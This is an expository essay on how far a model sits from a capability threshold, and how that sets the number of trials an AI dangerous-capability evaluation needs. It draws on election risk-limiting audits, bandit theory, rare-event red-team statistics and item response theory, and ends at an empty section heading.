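# How the distance from a decision threshold sets the precision an AI evaluation needs

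## Decision thresholds and the precision a verdict needs

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks (such as answering virology questions or breaking into software), scores the attempts and reports a number. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests largely to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, mount a serious cyberattack or cause harm on a similar scale.

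The number is an estimate, partly because the tester picks some tasks out of a much larger set and a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) also point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that nobody can yet read a model's abilities off its inner workings, so testers have to infer them from indirect tests and expert judgment. Their example is a test of whether a model can find security holes in software. If the hole appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the answer. Otherwise, it might still look the answer up online, and cutting the internet connection to prevent that means the test no longer resembles a real attack.

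The decision maker who has to act on the number usually has few options, such as releasing the model or holding it back, and adding safeguards or not. Choosing between them requires a capability threshold, a level of capability set in advance at which the decision changes. Gekker and colleagues imagine an official who worries that a software developer employed at a power plant, with no security training, could use an AI system to attack the plant from inside. One threshold they suggest is the ability to write malicious code that spreads through the plant's network and will probably escape standard security software. The safety frameworks that AI companies have published require safeguards or security measures when a model reaches a threshold, or a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

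An evaluation's verdict is the conclusion it supports about the threshold: below, above or unresolved. A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a verdict that a model is below a threshold it has reached, and a false alarm is a verdict that a model has reached a threshold it has not.

An evaluation meant only to settle a verdict seems to need only enough precision to settle it. Practitioners already reason this way. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, a model that looks far from any threshold can score modestly better than its predecessor without triggering in-depth testing, "since even significant measurement error would not suggest proximity to the threshold." The same gain could matter a great deal for a model close to a threshold.

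### Precision, accuracy and rigor

"Precision" here means only that sampling error is small. Sampling error is the random error that comes from using a limited number of tasks, attempts or participants. The standard error measures its typical size, which shrinks as that number grows.

Accuracy means small total error, including systematic error, which pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more trials. For AI, the most worrying kind is under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. Suppose a tester forgets to give a model a tool for running code, and it solves 30% of the tasks when it would have solved 55% with the tool. Using ten thousand tasks instead of a hundred would make the 30% estimate more precise, but if the threshold is 50%, the tester would still wrongly clear the model.

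Rigor is the care and resources that go into reducing both kinds of error. It includes running more trials, prompting the model better, checking for leaked answers, adding human comparison groups and giving outside experts time to review the results. "A rough test" could therefore mean a sound test with few trials, whose sampling error the tester can calculate from the data, or a badly built test, whose error may be impossible to estimate that way.

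### The argument in premises

Call the gap between a capability and the threshold, on the scale of the test, the distance. (The true distance runs from what the model can really do; the estimated distance runs from its score.) The argument then goes:

1. **The decision depends only on the side of the threshold.** If a rule requires stricter safeguards from a score of 50% upward, models at 5% and 25% get the same treatment, and nobody needs to know which is which. The premise strains where harm rises smoothly with capability, because a mistake just past the line then costs little and may not be worth much money to prevent.

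2. **The chance of landing on the wrong side falls as distance grows relative to error.** Take a standard error of five points and a threshold of 50%. A model whose true capability is 48% will score above the threshold about one time in three; a model at 30% will do so about three times in 100,000. These odds cover sampling error alone, and systematic error can put a capable model's score far below the threshold however many trials the tester runs.

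3. **Precision costs time and money.** The Frontier Model Forum puts mostly automated benchmark comparisons at days, and more targeted testing of a model near a threshold at anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks. Realistic simulations of an attack, with human participants, cost so much that developers may not be able to run them for every model. The price also depends on the choice of tasks, since tasks that are far too easy or far too hard use up trials without separating a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

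4. **So precision should match distance.** Spend little on a model far from the threshold and a lot on one close to it. The catch is that the tester does not know the distance before testing, so some rough measurement has to come first.

Stated this way, the argument is close to common sense, but common sense isn't enough to work out how much more testing a verdict requires when the distance from the threshold halves.

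### A worked case: auditing an election

American election officials use risk-limiting audits to answer that question for vote counts. Machines count most votes, and they can have bugs, bad settings or intruders. In an audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The decision threshold is a tie, and the distance from it is the winner's margin.

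The risk limit defines "strong evidence" here. It is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. Stopping short in that case is equivalent to a false clearance. The opposite error, a full hand count that only confirms the reported outcome, wastes labor but cannot overturn a correct result.

In the simplest kind of audit, ballot polling, officials need to know only the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a version that an observer could check with pencil and paper. For two candidates, and leaving out one refinement for now, officials start with a number $T = 1$ and draw ballots at random, one at a time. If a ballot shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply $T$ by twice the winner's reported share of the vote. If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply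 $T$ by twice the loser's reported share. They stop when $T$ passes one divided by the risk limit, which is 10 for a risk limit of 10%. $T$ measures how much better the ballots drawn so far fit the reported result than they fit a tie.

The cost of a close race falls out of this rule. Write $m$ for the margin as a fraction, so that a ten-point lead is $m = 0.1$. The winner's share is then $(1+m)/2$, and each ballot multiplies $T$ by either $1+m$ or $1-m$. A small margin hurts twice. Each ballot moves $T$ by less, and ballots for the winner outnumber ballots for the loser by less. On average the logarithm of $T$ grows by about $m^2/2$ per ballot, and it has to reach $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the risk limit. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the expected sample:

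$$\text{expected ballots} \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, use this formula as a rule of thumb, and *ClipAudit* (2017) traces it to the 2012 paper that introduced BRAVO, a standard ballot-polling method. At a 10% risk limit, the formula gives about 460 ballots for a ten-point margin and about 46,000 for a one-point margin, so dividing the margin by ten multiplies the number of ballots by a hundred.

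Lindeman and Stark do not print the formula, but they do give expected sample sizes, which makes for a useful check.

| Margin | Winner's share | Formula, 10% risk limit | Lindeman and Stark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60% | 115 | 120 |
| 10 points | 55% | 460 | 480 |
| 4 points | 52% | 2,880 | 3,860 |
| 1 point | 50.5% | 46,000 | (no figure) |

The first two rows agree well. The third doesn't, and the refinement left out above explains why. In their examples Lindeman and Stark test the sample against a share one point lower than the reported one, so that a slightly overstated result will not send officials into a pointless full count. For a winner at 60% this hardly matters. For a winner at 52% it cuts the lead under test from four points to two, and the sample grows accordingly. (At 50.5% a full point of slack is impossible, since it would put the winner below half.)

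These figures are averages, so they are a poor guide to how many ballots to draw first. Ottoboni and colleagues note that a first sample of the expected size will complete the audit only a bit more than half the time. For a 90% chance of stopping without a second draw, officials need roughly two to four times as many ballots.

The formula does not include the number of voters. In 2008, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark estimate that checking about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win.

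It is hard to persuade people that such small samples are enough. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and that one of the contests was a Senate race with a 12-point margin. At a 10% risk limit, the formula would give a sample of about 320 ballots out of roughly ten million. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" and wanted every ballot counted. Her objection is mistaken as far as it concerns who got more votes, because with a sound paper trail and a 12-point lead, counting the remaining millions of ballots would add almost nothing to the evidence. Logan also wanted officials to verify voters' citizenship, but a full count would help no more than a sample with that, since neither checks who cast the ballots.

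Georgia's 2020 presidential race had a much narrower margin, with Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 0.3% in the machine count. At a 10% risk limit, the formula gives an average sample of about 510,000 ballots. A good chance of finishing in one round would require one or two million, and workers would have to find each one individually in storage. According to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), an efficient audit at that margin meant a full manual count, and workers in all 159 counties hand-counted just over five million ballots. This eliminated sampling error, but people can still miscount. The Georgia Secretary of State cites research that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts, several times the margin. In this audit, most counties found no change, the worst county was off by 0.73%, and the result stood.

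Few races are as close as Georgia's. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated that, if the reported results of the 2016 presidential election were correct, a sample of 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the winner in 42 states at a risk limit of 5%. If every state had been audited with the effort Georgia needed, nearly all of that work would have gone to contests that were never in doubt.

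In ballot polling, the sample size depends on the squared margin, but other methods can need far fewer ballots. In a comparison audit, officials check each sampled paper ballot against the machine's record of that same ballot. If they find no discrepancies, Lindeman and Stark's formula requires only $4.8/m$ ballots at a 10% risk limit, where $m$ is now the margin as a share of all ballots cast. For a one-point margin, that is 480 ballots instead of 46,000. In 2011, Merced County, California, used this method to confirm a mayoral race with a margin of about 2.7%, with 198 draws from 7,120 ballots. A better stopping rule can also reduce the number of ballots needed. With a reported share of 75% and a first round of 50 ballots, the older BRAVO rule requires 34 votes for the winner before the audit can stop, while the MINERVA rule in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020)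 requires 31. A closer race requires more ballots under each of these methods, but how many more depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to measure.

An AI tester is worse off than an election official in two respects. Before sampling any ballots, the official can estimate the distance from the threshold using the reported margin, while the tester has to estimate it from the scores of earlier models and cheap benchmarks. The official can also count every ballot if the sample is inconclusive. No finite set of tasks covers a model's whole capability, so an AI evaluation, unlike an election audit, can end with the verdict unresolved.

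### What the claim leaves alone

Testing still has to be careful when a small sample is enough. Ninety-seven ballots can settle the result in California only if they are the ballots voters cast, the list of where ballots are stored is complete, and the draw is random. Lindeman and Stark want officials to check the custody of the paper first, and warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater." That check has to be just as thorough when the margin is wide. Similarly, if a model scores 40 points below a threshold, the tester needs few trials, but still needs some reason to believe that poor elicitation doesn't account for the gap.

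The claim also doesn't help anyone decide where a threshold should lie, so a developer could follow all the advice about matching precision to distance and still get a confident verdict about a threshold in the wrong place. In an election the threshold is already set, since the candidate with more votes wins, but somebody has to choose one for AI. Gekker and colleagues mention two ways to do it. One is to work back from a level of risk that society will not accept, and the other is to set the threshold where a model would exceed the capabilities that attackers already have. They also want experts to settle the threshold while designing the evaluation, to prevent arguments about it after the scores are in. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its report offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to call for safeguards, and leaves that to future work.

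## How distance from the threshold sets the number of trials

One way to argue that a model is safe to release is to show that it is too weak to do serious harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts this argument for systems with low enough capability, but says confidence in it should decrease as test results approach the threshold. A tester can use a short calculation to find how quickly sampling error should reduce that confidence.

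### The inverse-square rule

Suppose a tester draws $n$ tasks at random from a large pool and gives a model one attempt at each. The model would solve a fraction $p$ of the whole pool, and the tester wants to know whether $p$ is below a threshold of 50%. The tester sees only the fraction solved in the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that fraction as

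$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with the observed score standing in for $p$. For 100 tasks and a model near 50%, this comes to five points.

The tester clears a model if it scores below some cutoff, and for now treats every other model as having reached the threshold. Where should the cutoff go, and how many tasks does the test need? A model exactly at the threshold should fall below the cutoff at most 5% of the time, since that would be a false clearance. Scores from a large sample roughly follow a bell curve, so the cutoff has to lie 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. A model that really is below the threshold, by a distance $d$, should land above the cutoff at most 5% of the time, since that would be a false alarm. So the cutoff also has to lie 1.645 standard errors above that model's true rate. Both can hold only if $d$ is at least 3.29 standard errors. Writing $z_\alpha$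 and $z_\beta$ for the number of standard errors that the two risks require, and solving for $n$, gives

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With a 50% threshold and a 5% risk of each error, this is about $2.7/d^2$.

| Distance below a 50% threshold | Trials | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30 | 35% |
| 10 points | 270 | 45% |
| 5 points | 1,080 | 47.5% |
| 1 point | 27,000 | 49.5% |

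Halving the distance quadruples the number of trials needed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$. The bell-curve approximation is good even in the top row. A tester who runs 30 trials and clears any model that succeeds in ten or fewer will wrongly clear a model with a 50% success rate about 4.9% of the time, and correctly clear one with a 20% success rate about 97% of the time.

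The rule for election audits contains the same square. A winner's margin is twice the distance between the winner's share and a tie, so a ten-point distance corresponds to a 20-point margin. At a 5% risk limit, the audit formula gives about 150 ballots for that margin. This is fewer than 270 because an audit can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and 150 is the average number of ballots it checks.

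The number of trials depends less on the confidence required than on the distance from the threshold. Cutting both error risks from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction, takes about 3.5 times as many trials, which is a smaller increase than halving the distance requires.

The distance in the formula is a guess, since the tester has to choose $n$ before seeing any results. Luckily, a bad guess does limited damage. Say the tester plans for ten points and runs 270 trials, but the model is really only five points below the threshold. Its true rate then sits right on the cutoff, and the tester will clear it only half the time. The risk of false clearance stays at 5% or less, because the tester placed the cutoff by measuring down from the threshold and not up from the guess. (All of this leaves out systematic error, which can defeat the test at any $n$.)

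Often the tester can't choose $n$ either, because a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. The formula then gives the smallest distance that the benchmark can resolve, which for a 50% threshold is $1.645/\sqrt{n}$. This is about 13 points for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and about 2.3 points for the 5,000 problems in MATH. The hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, has 26 questions in its validation set and can resolve only about 32 points, so a tester can use it to clear only models that are far below the threshold.

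The same square relationship applies to studies with human participants, where each trial is a person and costs far more. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments on uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. They recommend that researchers choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern (their example is a fivefold improvement) and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Behavioral scientists commonly settle for 80%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 65 to 75% more participants.

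Vaccaro and colleagues think that most existing uplift studies, including ones by OpenAI and Meta, are too small. "No significant difference" is the expected result when the sample is too small to reveal a difference, so it is no evidence of safety, though researchers tend to read it that way. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that the effect lies inside bounds they set in advance. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to clear the model, and it makes a small sample count against clearing it.

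### Repeated attempts and related tasks

Only independent trials count toward the rule, and testers often have fewer of these than they report. A tester with 100 tasks can let a model try each one ten times and report 1,000 attempts. But if the model has failed a task nine times, a tenth failure adds little information.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this overlap. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to luck on a particular attempt. At $\rho = 0$, another attempt at an old task is as good as a new task. At $\rho = 1$, the model either always solves a given task or always fails it, and repeats add nothing. In between, $m$ attempts at one task have $m$ variances of their own plus $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $\rho$ times as large as a variance. The variance of the score is therefore larger than it would be for independent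 trials by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of attempts by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten attempts per task and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 180 independent trials. A tester who treats all 1,000 as independent believes the test can resolve five points when it can resolve only about twelve.

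A $\rho$ of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a benchmark in which a model has to combine facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, a version of GPT-4o with web search solved 6.6% of attempts, with a $\rho$ of 0.30. Given the design effect, the 1,664 attempts (26 questions with 64 attempts each) are equivalent to only about 83 independent trials. The standard error is therefore 2.7 percentage points, while the naive formula gives 0.6.

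Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high $\rho$ as a sign of reliability, which makes sense when judging whether an agent behaves consistently. But a high $\rho$ is a disadvantage when judging the average success rate, because each repeat adds less information.

The benefit of repeating tasks is also limited. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent trials approaches the number of tasks divided by $\rho$, so 100 tasks at $\rho = 0.5$ can never be worth more than 200 independent trials. Settling a distance of five points takes 1,080 independent trials, so the tester needs at least 540 different tasks, even with unlimited attempts at each. Miller considers a case where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which is equivalent to $\rho = 1/3$. In that case, a second attempt at every task cuts the variance of the score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and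 no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

For a fixed number of attempts, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating tasks does. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks instead of ten makes the standard error 68% smaller. They assume a $\rho$ of about 0.83, which is higher than any value they measured, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, and at 0.5 the reduction is still 65%. Repeats make sense mainly when another attempt costs much less than writing another task, as may well be true for a realistic simulated cyberattack.

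Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove the luck between attempts. In one example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, which is exactly the total variance of a single attempt at the ordinary temperature, and the tester can no longer reduce any of it by averaging repeated attempts. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score itself. In Miller's other example, the score rises from 67% to 75%, a change that could easily alter the verdict near a threshold.

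Different tasks can also overlap when they share a text or template. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

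Ignoring such overlaps seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Testers whose standard errors are that far off would need about three to six times as many trials to get the precision they report. They will rarely notice the problem when a model is far from the threshold. But if a standard error is half its correct size, the cutoff is too near the threshold, and the risk of clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to about 21%.

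### Sorting several capabilities at once

A developer usually has to test a model against several thresholds on one budget. Suppose it tests for four dangerous skills, each with a threshold at 50%, and the model's true scores are 40, 30, 20 and 5 points below. By the inverse-square rule, these need about 17, 30, 68 and 1,080 independent trials, so the last skill takes 90% of the total. If the developer split the same 1,200 trials equally, it would run far more than it needs for the first three skills, and would show that the model is below the fourth threshold only about half the time.

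The general form of this problem comes from the theory of bandits, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts and chooses which to pull next after each pull. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study a player who has to sort the arms by whether their average payout is above or below a threshold. They compare this to an exam, in which everyone above the pass mark passes. The more familiar problem, finding the best few arms, is like a contest.

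Let $\mu_i$ be the true average of arm $i$, $\tau$ the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance that the player picks. The difficulty of the whole problem is

$$H = \sum_i \frac{1}{(|\mu_i - \tau| + \varepsilon)^2}$$

which, when $\varepsilon$ is zero, is the sum of the inverse squared distances. With $T$ pulls in total, Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of putting at least one arm on the wrong side falls roughly as $e^{-cT/H}$, where $c$ is a constant. They prove it in both directions. Their own method achieves this rate, and no method can beat it across all problems of the same difficulty, even if the player knows every distance in advance and lacks only the side of the threshold on which each arm lies.

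The theorem gives only a loose estimate of the absolute number of trials. Apart from some slowly growing terms, and for noise of unit size, the constant is 3 in the bound that no method can beat and 1/64 in the bound for the paper's method, so they differ by a factor of almost 200. The simple formula is a better guide for budgeting trials. But the theorem does show that the inverse-square relationship isn't an artifact of one particular test, and that a cleverer way of distributing the trials won't avoid it.

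Their method also doesn't require the tester to know the distances before testing. It starts by pulling every arm once. Before each later pull, it multiplies each arm's estimated distance by the square root of that arm's number of pulls so far, then pulls the arm with the smallest product. This is roughly the arm whose side of the threshold is least certain, measured in standard errors. In the long run, each arm's share of pulls is proportional to the inverse square of its distance.

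The tolerance $\varepsilon$ creates an indifference zone, a band around the threshold in which either verdict is acceptable because a mistake there does little harm. Without this zone, a capability exactly on the threshold would have a distance of zero and need infinitely many trials. With a threshold of 50% and an $\varepsilon$ of five points, that capability counts as five points away, and the band runs from 45% to 55%. The mathematics doesn't determine the band's width, so someone has to judge that treating a model at 54% like one at 46% would do little extra damage.

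### Thresholds for rare events

For some harms, a threshold of 50% would be much too lenient, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. So a developer might put the threshold at 1%, or far lower.

The rule of thumb that a result far from the threshold can be rough fails below a 1% threshold, because a model's success rate can be at most one percentage point lower. Even a model that never succeeds needs hundreds of trials before a tester can distinguish it from one that succeeds 1% of the time. Success rates can be much further above the threshold, and a rough test is enough for those. If a model succeeds three times in ten attempts, the tester can stop, since a model with a 1% success rate would do that in only about one in 9,000 such tests.

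A model with a true success rate of 1% fails all of $n$ independent trials with probability $0.99^n$. This probability first drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 trials without a success (299 "clean" trials) rule out a success rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

However, even models well below the threshold often fail this test. A model at half the threshold rate gets through 299 trials without a success only about 22% of the time, and a model at a tenth of the threshold rate still fails about one time in four. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1 in 5,800, or 58 times below the threshold. A tester can fail fewer of these models by allowing some successes, but then needs more trials to keep the same protection against wrongly clearing a model. Allowing one success takes 473 trials and raises the half-rate model's chance of passing only to 32%. Raising it to 95%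 takes about 3,100 trials, with 22 successes allowed.

The inverse-square rule still applies here if distance means a ratio. Write the distance as a fraction $f$ of the threshold rate $p$, so that $d = fp$. The formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 (1-p)}{f^2\, p}$$

For a fixed ratio, then, a threshold ten times lower needs about ten times as many trials. (For the half-rate model the formula gives about 4,300 trials where the exact calculation gives 3,100, because it ignores the fact that the safer model's results scatter less.)

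Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to extreme cases in red-teaming, where testers play the attacker and try to get harmful output from a model. The table below gives the number of clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful output, needed to rule out each attack success rate. It also gives the chance that a model with exactly that rate would have clean results on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

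| True rate of harm | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. She uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. Suppose that a dangerous model does harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. The likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts is then

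$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower their belief that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 44%. Comparing with a model that never does harm, rather than one that does harm at half the dangerous rate, is less demanding, but it only lowers the ratio to 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

At a rate of 1%, the same 520 prompts are quite informative. A model at that rate would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one would be evidence that the true rate is lower. Because one harmful output and none both suggest a rate below 1%, Kaur's emphasis on a clean run being the stronger evidence makes the comparison sound more striking than it is.

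Below some rate, a developer can't afford a benchmark large enough to be informative. Kaur puts this boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000, assuming at most 100,000 prompts and requiring only that a clean result halve the odds that the model is dangerous. Running a million prompts would lower the boundary tenfold, and automated testing may make that affordable. But the prompts have to be close to independent, and a million prompts written from 40,000 templates are not. With 25 prompts per template and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, they provide as much information as about 290,000 independent prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic capability lies below the boundary, since nobody has good estimates of those rates. She advises developers who suspect that the rate is that low to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence.

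Kaur then compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven are large enough for a clean run to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of a clean run on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Kaur also calculated each suite's chance of detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another when the higher rate is 1%. The chances ranged from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100, with HarmBench at 19% and AdvBench at 23%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

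These percentages concern a comparison between two models, which is harder than placing one model below a threshold. Kaur's audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures harmful output. The audit does show that suites of this size can support claims about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but not about harms that occur once in ten thousand.

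In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reach a similar conclusion from published evaluation data. They treat "the model can't do this" as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The tester assumes that the success rate is at or above the threshold and must observe enough failures to reject that assumption. They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small to show it was absent at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

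Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test adds another chance of a false clearance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For ten capabilities with a 1% threshold, each test then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks. The two positions are compatible because the correction always makes a study's starting assumption harder to reject. This makes danger harder to find in an ordinary uplift study, which starts by assuming that the model makes no difference. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start by assuming that the model is dangerous, so a strict correction makes it harder to clear.

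To get past Kaur's boundary, a developer has to make each trial more informative. Kaur imagines a full red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in her 0.1% example. The figures are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between them. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. The whole campaign also has to count as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply. An independent repeat means starting over with a different expert. To find out how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models, a developer has to run it on a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none of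 them report the result.

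## Choosing test tasks that are informative at the threshold

The inverse-square rule treats every task as equally useful. This is reasonable when the threshold is a success rate on a fixed pool of tasks. But a threshold can also be set by how difficult a task the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and then the tester has to choose which tasks to use. A hundred tasks that nearly every recent model solves, or that almost none does, give little evidence of whether a model is just below or just above such a threshold.

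### Item information

Educational testers have a simple model of this, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places test takers and test questions ("items") on the same scale. The chance of success, $p$, depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The unit of this scale is the logit. The gap in logits between a test taker's ability and an item's difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a gap of zero, the test taker succeeds half the time. A test taker one logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one three logits above it succeeds 95% of the time. The success rate is 27% at one logit below the item's difficulty and 5% at three logits below.

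One answer to an item provides an amount of information about ability equal to $p(1-p)$. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, a guide for educational testers, gives the standard error of the estimated ability as

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the items. Information is greatest at $p = 0.5$, when nobody can predict the answer. Here is what this means for a model whose ability is exactly at the threshold:

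| Gap between the tasks and the threshold | Success rate on tasks that are too hard | Standard error with 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 logit | 27% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 logits | 12% | 0.31 | 240 |
| 3 logits | 5% | 0.47 | 550 |
| 4 logits | 2% | 0.75 | 1,400 |

Tasks that are too easy by the same amount are equally uninformative. Task difficulty doesn't have to match the threshold exactly, since a tester needs only about a quarter more tasks if they are off by one logit. If they are off by three logits, though, a tester needs about 550 tasks to get the same precision as 100 well-matched ones.

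A score on tasks matched to the threshold measures ability more precisely than a score on much harder tasks, even though the standard error of a raw score gets smaller as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. For a model at the threshold, the score on 100 matched tasks has a standard error of five points, while the score on 100 tasks that are three logits too hard has one of only about two points. But a gain of a tenth of a logit in ability adds 2.5 points to the score on the matched tasks and less than half a point to the score on the hard ones.

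With a 5% risk of each error, a tester can tell which side of the threshold a model is on if the model is at least 3.29 standard errors away. That distance is about 0.7 logits with 100 tasks matched to the threshold in difficulty, and about 1.5 logits with 100 tasks that are three logits off. So a tester who reports only an average standard error for the whole scale, or only the one at the model's own score, may overstate the test's precision at the threshold.

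### Tests built for a pass mark

Licensing exams pose the same problem, since the examiner cares mainly about whether a candidate is above the pass mark, or cut score. In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum analyzed tests designed for this purpose. He assumed that the test makers could name one ability level that was definitely too low and another that was definitely high enough, with an indifference zone between them. He then looked for the item difficulties and cut score that would misclassify the fewest people outside that zone. Frederic Lord's 1980 book on item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, gives equations for a test's information at any point on the scale. Test makers can use them to calculate the standard error at the cut score before anyone takes the test.

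Computers let examiners choose items during the exam. In an adaptive test meant to measure ability, they choose items near the candidate's estimated ability, while in a computerized classification test they can choose items near the cut score instead. The difference matters most for candidates far from the cut. Someone three logits below it will fail nearly every item matched to the cut, so the examiner gets a poor estimate of ability but can confidently fail the candidate. For instance, a candidate exactly at the cut would solve one or fewer of 20 such items only about twice in 100,000 exams, so a score of one is strong evidence that the candidate is below the cut.

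An examiner can also choose between different rules for when to stop. The guide to adaptive tests describes stopping when the estimated ability is more than 1.96 standard errors from the pass mark. Linacre, in *Classification and Measurement*, describes an alternative with a boundary on each side of the mark. The computer calculates how probable the candidate's answers would be for someone at each boundary and compares the two probabilities, much as a ballot-polling audit compares the reported result with a tie. Linacre says the choice depends on which criteria the testing agency can more easily establish and explain to the public.

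Even well-chosen items can't make up for a very short test. Emons and Sijtsma expected that, on short scales, verdicts would be uncertain across a large part of the scale around the cut, even with highly informative items. Under the Rasch model, ten items perfectly matched to the cut give a standard error of 0.63 logits, so a 95% band around the cut runs from the ability to solve 22% of those items to the ability to solve 78%.

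The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, therefore ask test makers to report the standard error near each cut score. AI testers could do the same now, provided they can locate the threshold on the difficulty scale.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

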